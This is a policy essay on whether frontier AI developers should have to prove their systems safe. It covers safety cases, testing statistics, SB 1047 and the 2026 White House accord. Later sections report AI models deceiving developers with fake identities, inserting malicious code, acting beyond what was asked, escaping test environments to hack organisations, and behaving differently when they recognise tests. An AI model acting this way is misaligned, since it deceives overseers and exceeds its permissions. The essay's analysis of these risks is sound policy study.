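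He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching would then raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%, since (1 − risk) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

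Few people face that choice, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Waiting pays only if the starting risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Below that, he would launch at once. A starting risk of 20% justifies waiting about eight months, and a risk of 50% about nine years.

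The model overestimates the deaths from a short delay. It assumes a yearly death rate of 1/40, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but the actual rate of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Using the actual rate lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6%.

More importantly, Bostrom also leaves out future generations, counting only the interests of people who already exist. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse that view all things considered. He treats it as one part of a fuller moral view. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

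Bostrom's later models are closer to Bengio's proposal than the surgery comparison suggests. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a capable system, because they can then study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In one version, developers test the system repeatedly, launch it if the results are good and keep working on it if they are bad. Deployment would then have to wait for evidence, which is much of what a burden of proof would require, although Bengio wants some of that evidence before training rather than after it.

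### A break-even example

Simpler arithmetic shows what a delay has to achieve. Suppose AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. Extinction would cost 8 billion, so the delay saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than

6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

If AI would prevent 60 million deaths a year, the figure is 0.75 percentage points. This assumes that AI would prevent nearly every death in the world, starting in the first year. Bostrom himself expects medical gains from systems just short of that level to arrive slowly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients.

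Both thresholds look low compared with a 5% risk, since a year's delay would have to remove only about a seventh of that risk in the harder case and about a seventieth in the easier one. But delay might not reduce the risk at all. Safety researchers might learn nothing during the year, or a less careful developer might catch up, and lives would then be lost for no gain. If an extra year has only a one-in-four chance of helping, it has to cut the risk by 3 percentage points when it does help to justify losing 60 million lives.

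The calculation also leaves out other extinction risks that AI might remove. If AI would have removed a separate risk of 0.1 percentage points a year, the lower threshold would rise from 0.075 to 0.175 points. Most people who die in a given year are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would lower the threshold, unless AI would have given those people centuries more.

Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives while a year's delay would prevent few of them. Jones found an exception when AI permanently lengthens lives, because future people would benefit too. In one of his scenarios, that gain justified accepting an extinction risk of about 90%. His result depends on the view that a world with more people alive at any one time is better, which many people would reject.

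### Rivals and large firms

A rule that binds only careful developers could make the world less safe. Bostrom warns that a pause could move work underground, to less scrupulous companies or to less cooperative states. A pause that exempted national security could shift development into military programmes, with less openness and perhaps worse safety research. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers might make a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ended.

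In his July 2024 answers to critics, Bengio accepted that competition with China was a serious concern, but replied that a loss of control would harm everyone, whichever country built the system, so rival governments have a common interest in preventing it. He wants treaties with ways to verify compliance. This is a good argument for negotiating, but a weaker one for acting alone in the meantime. A country with a long lead could require its own developers to prove their systems are safe and still stay ahead, but a slow approval process could use up a lead of a few months.

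Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. That weakens the claim that the industry would never accept one, and suggests that some companies keep going partly because their competitors do. If so, companies might accept a rule that applied to all of them more readily than they would slow down alone. But a public call is easy to make, and it doesn't guarantee that a company would submit its next model to a test it might fail.

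The other worry is that the burden of proof would concentrate the industry, because large companies can afford lawyers, evaluators and months of delay more easily than small ones. Castro and McLaughlin report that small online advertising firms lost 30% of their market share after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues answered this worry in their 2024 *Science* paper by reserving the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems. That protects most small firms, which cannot afford to train such systems, but not one trying to build a frontier system. A handful of approved companies could also gain a great deal of political power. Bengio shares that fear and wants democratic oversight of those companies.

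### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, whose effects took decades to spread because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect society to have time to notice and fix problems, so they favour resilience (the ability to withstand harm and recover from it) over trying to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands.

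Some critics of restrictions on advanced AI think they would be hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. They also think restrictions would leave a few companies in control, so one leak or failure could do great damage to a society that had not prepared for it. They argue that a developer can't make a model safe in isolation, because the same persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud. They would place many defences outside the model, in email filters and in software that finds security flaws before attackers do. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new applications, and prefers rules for particular uses.

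Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works for harms that people survive and can learn from, but people could not recover from permanently losing control of an AI system. The speed of adoption also matters less for this danger than for economic growth, because a system could do damage from inside a laboratory before any business had adopted it. The agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 were a small example. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those organisations survived and that better cyber defences would have helped. They would be right about the defences, but a government could pay for those and also restrict the most dangerous systems.

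In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that lawmakers who demand too much evidence before they regulate may never get it, partly because AI companies hold so much of it. Harms that have already happened are also easier to study than harms without precedent. Tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. Casper and his co-authors therefore want early rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document systems, report incidents and give outside researchers access.

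That argument is a good answer to anyone who would wait for proof of harm, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who also want more transparency and incident reporting. It also does not justify keeping a model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe, because a government could impose every duty on Casper's list and still bear the burden of showing that a model is unsafe.

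### California's SB 1047

California came close to writing part of the burden of proof into law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the early text, a developer would have had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties.

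The determination exempted a developer from most of the bill's other duties. Without it, a developer could still train the model, but had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety plan, and hold back release if an unreasonable risk remained. Companies made these judgments themselves, under penalty of perjury, and no official had to approve a model. Even the early bill was therefore milder than the rule Bengio now proposes.

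Legislators weakened the bill further by dropping the positive safety determination, limiting the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, removing the perjury penalty and abandoning a planned new regulator. The final version required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harm. In most cases the attorney general could have sought penalties only after a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and would have had to show in court that the developer had broken the law, so much of the burden of proof had returned to the state.

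OpenAI said California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving would not exempt a company, because the bill covered any company doing business in California. Other critics worried that it would hurt developers of open models, who cannot control what people do with a model after release. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes made to it, concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

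Nobody could test these predictions, because the bill never took effect. The best evidence comes from other industries:

- The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that introductions of new drugs in the United States fell by more than half after a 1962 law required makers to prove that their drugs worked. Introductions also fell in Britain, though less steeply, so the law probably explains only part of the drop.
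- In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new apps fell by half.

Both findings support the claim that costly rules mean fewer new products. They don't show that the public was worse off, since safety rules are meant to keep some products off the market. They also may not apply to frontier AI, where a few rich companies already spend vast sums on each model. China is a closer comparison. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for many public chatbots, mostly to control what they say, and Chinese developers have continued to advance quickly. That is evidence against the idea that any check before release cripples an industry, but passing a content review is much easier than showing that a system will stay under human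 control.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He mentioned innovation, but he objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the public could get a false sense of security. Taken seriously, that objection supports covering more models. He also wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about AI systems, the kind of demand that Casper and his co-authors warned about a few months later. In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents but does not require them to show that a model is safe before they release it.

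## Whether developers could show that an advanced AI system is safe

A law that went further than SB 53 and put the burden of proof on developers would have to define what counts as proof. People can type anything into a frontier model and use it for purposes its makers never considered, so no developer could check every case. Requiring literal proof of safety would therefore in effect ban development. A looser standard, which developers could meet by running some tests that found no problems, would change very little because companies already do that.

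In *Taking Control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted governments to require "affirmative safety", meaning positive evidence that the risks are acceptably low, but they admitted that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If they are right, the requirement would halt the most dangerous work until somebody worked out how to meet it. That would suit people who want a long pause, but not those who expect something like the licensing of medicines, where drug makers already know how to run a clinical trial.

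### Thresholds instead of proof

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose a middle course in which a regulator lists the kinds of harm it worries about and sets a risk threshold for each, above which it will not allow the activity. The developer must then show that its training and deployment practices keep each risk below the threshold. Their illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control and for biological weapons made with AI's help, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

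The proposal separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how much risk there is. Answers to the political question differ widely. The strictest limit in Jones's table of acceptable one-time extinction risks was 1.9%, which is 1,900 times the threshold that Wasil and colleagues suggest for loss of control. Jones weighed the risk against enormous benefits, whereas Wasil and colleagues followed engineering practice.

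They also don't specify whether their illustrative thresholds apply to a model, a company or a year, so a regulator would have to decide. The choice matters because if each of the roughly twenty-five models above the AI Act's computing threshold carried a 1-in-100,000 risk, the combined risk would be about 1 in 4,000.

The technical question is harder. In the United States, the designer of a nuclear reactor has to show that damage to the core would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that figure because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to another. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large neural network goes wrong. Wasil and colleagues would therefore let developers combine several kinds of evidence:

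- Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice gives an AI system feedback while it learns a task, and an expert then checks whether the system learned the task or only learned to give answers the novice would believe.
- Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. Testers might train some models to follow instructions always and others to follow them only when monitored, then ask developers to tell them apart in cases where their outputs are identical.
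- Developmental evidence comes from the way developers built the system, and would ideally include mathematical proofs that it stays within certain limits.

The second test is a good one because a developer could not pass it by pointing to the system's good behaviour. But in 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from the detailed study of neural networks' internal workings that could add much to an argument for safety.

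### Building a safety case

A safety case provides the argument needed to connect this kind of evidence to the threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts: an objective (such as keeping a risk below a threshold), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the arguments hold. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe unless the arguments convince them otherwise. The format therefore includes the strong version of the precautionary principle, but it binds a company only if somebody can stop the release when the argument fails.

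Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics complained that companies were following design rules without considering whether the whole system was safe. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they are, and critics say they can give false assurance.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that a system is safe into four types. Developers could argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that it could not cause one under the restrictions in place (control), or that it would not cause one even though it could (trustworthiness). People could also rely on AI advisers that they have good reason to think are at least as credible as human experts (deference).

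Inability is the easiest to argue. Take a company that wants to offer a model to anyone with a free account and maintains that it lacks the skills to help cause a mass-casualty disaster. Combining the sketch by Buhl and colleagues with the structure that Clymer and colleagues set out, the case would run roughly as follows:

1. The case covers this model, with this form of access, until better tools or further training improve it by more than a stated margin. After that the company must write a new case.
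2. The objective is a probability below 1 in 10 million a year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
3. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, has listed ways in which users or the model could cause such an event if nothing restrained them.
4. The team has designed simpler tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do.
5. The model fails the tasks even after developers train it on human demonstrations of how to do them.
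6. That training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
7. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the model and its users will be.

Clymer and colleagues think the last step may be the hardest to justify, since a small team won't discover every piece of software that users might connect to the model. The steps also don't show that the risk is as low as the objective requires. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the red team missed a workable strategy and, if it did, a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that somebody uses it to cause the disaster. That alone gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the objective. To get down to 1 in 10 million, the company would need to be extraordinarily sure of its own reasoning, and nothing in the list could make it that sure.

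Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. After the hacking incidents of 2026, no one could credibly argue that the strongest agents are unable to break into other organisations' computers. Developers then have to argue from control. They assume that the model or its users will try the best strategy available to them, and a red team tests whether restrictions and monitoring would stop it. The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't assume the model has good intentions. But some of the incidents began when models reached the internet from test environments, so developers have already misjudged what their restrictions would prevent.

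A trustworthiness argument would still hold if the restrictions failed, but it needs evidence that the model will keep behaving well in situations unlike those its developers tested. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

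### How much testing would be enough

A developer might hope to skip these arguments and test the system so heavily that the results speak for themselves. Some simple statistics limit how far that can go. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of uses, and testers run *n* independent trials. The probability that every trial is clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

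(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded from 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million trials without a failure. One failure in that many trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

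Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. If people use a system a billion times a day, that rate means 1,000 failures a day. Most failures do no lasting harm, but a regulator might want fewer than one expected failure a year that causes irreversible harm. At 365 billion uses a year, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion trials without such a failure, and somebody would have to judge the outcome of each one.

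Engineers reduce the testing needed to show that failures are rare by combining safeguards. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together once in a million, and testers need only about 3,000 failure-free trials of each. But AI safeguards are unlikely to be independent, since a trick that gets past a model's training may also get past a second model that monitors it.

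The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three million variations on the same question don't count as 3 million independent trials. After release, millions of people may look for ways to make the model misbehave, with more time and imagination than the testers had. Clymer and colleagues also describe "black swans", inputs rare enough to be missing from the tests but common enough to turn up in deployment. Many clean trials are therefore good evidence about ordinary mistakes in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about attacks or unusual situations.

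### Models that recognise tests

The bound can fail completely if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and cut emissions while it lasted.

If a model recognises a share *s* of its tests and always behaves well in those, only (1 − *s*)*n* trials are informative, and the bound becomes 3/((1 − *s*)*n*). With 3 million clean trials and a model that recognises 90% of them, testers have shown a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, a bound ten times higher than they think. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. Testers generally don't know *s*, so they can't simply correct for it.

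Models can recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task, the setting that matters most for loss of control.

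The experiment shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they notice unprompted or behave differently when they do. A 2026 finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute comes closer. In the institute's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects, and it did such things more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

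That finding complicates the usual worry that a model will behave better in a test than outside it, because a model that thinks nothing is real might behave worse. The head of the institute's alignment red team answered that the model's reasoning was uncertain, and that it also attacked targets it had said were real. A model that recognises a test can therefore bias the results in either direction. Both are a problem for a developer who carries the burden of proof, because the model may be behaving well only for the test, and the developer can always dismiss bad behaviour by saying the model thought nothing was real.

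### Computing a bound on harm

Bengio wants to replace testing in advance with a calculation made each time an AI system is about to act. He and his colleagues set out the mathematics in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). A separate system, the guardrail, compares many theories of how the world works with the data. For each theory, it estimates how likely the proposed action is to cause harm, and it blocks the action if the estimate is too high under a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

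Suppose three theories remain, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the chance of harm under them is 0.1%, 2% and 60% respectively. The weighted average is about 3.6%. A guardrail that uses the highest chance of harm under any theory at least a tenth as probable as the leading one would exclude the third theory and give 2%. Lowering the cutoff to a twentieth would include the third theory and give 60%. With a limit of 5%, the first guardrail would allow the action and the second would block it.

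The guardrail has an advantage over testing because it assesses the situation in which the system is about to act, so a developer doesn't have to assume that tests resemble use. But the bound holds only if the true theory is among those the guardrail treats as plausible, and someone has to define harm precisely enough for a computer to estimate it. Because nobody can consider every theory of the world, in practice a neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and the guarantee wouldn't cover the network's mistakes.

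A low bound on the risk of harm from each action may also allow a high total risk over billions of actions. Bengio and his colleagues treated turning their theorems into a working guardrail as an open problem, and nobody has yet demonstrated a guardrail that gives reliable bounds for a frontier system. If somebody did, the developer would still have to show that the guardrail worked correctly, though that might be easier than showing that an agent with its own goals did.

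### What companies show now

Companies' own safety reports come closest to safety cases in practice. Most are based on a safety framework, a policy in which the company names dangerous capabilities and promises extra safeguards once a model reaches them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give meaningful help with weapons such as biological ones. Its safety argument thus shifted from inability (the model can't give such help) to control (safeguards prevent it from doing so). Anthropic had not established that the model was that dangerous, but under its policy uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards, so it had placed the burden of proof on itself for that decision.

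Later that year Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of the same model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. The argument and the review were both substantive, but "very low" is not a numerical estimate, and METR had no power to stop anything. Anthropic chose the standard, wrote the case and made the decision. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

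In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions and work on the failings.

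OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a launch for safety, even at a commercial cost. But it is a poor test of the burden of proof, because OpenAI had found evidence of bad behaviour, and a regulator who had to prove danger might also have blocked the model. A better test would be a model whose results were unclear.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to scrap the model but should not have been the one to decide. Competitors gain when a company holds back, and when the news broke, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had also apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. An outside judge who depends on a company's disclosures would be vulnerable to the same kind of delay.

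### The White House accord

The day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection: internal controls on what their models can do, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the rest.

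The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Tom Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the agreement lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

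The auditors could still help, since an outsider with good access may find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to publish. However, their task under the accord is to assess whether a company's controls are working, and a company could pass with controls that work as designed but are too weak for the model. If an auditor can't tell whether the controls work, nothing in the accord keeps the model off the market, so the accord does not shift the burden of proof to the company.

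The US government has put firmer pressure on developers in other cases. An executive order of June 2026 authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models, as quoted in NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. But that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier developers. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

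If companies need the government's agreement before a full release, this framework shifts more of the burden of proof than the accord, the scrapping of Astra 6.1 or any company's safety report. It might come closer to prior authorisation than the EU's AI Act does. But according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had not published the framework by 13 October, and it was unclear which models it covered. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has to show that a model is safe or only has to avoid an official's objection.
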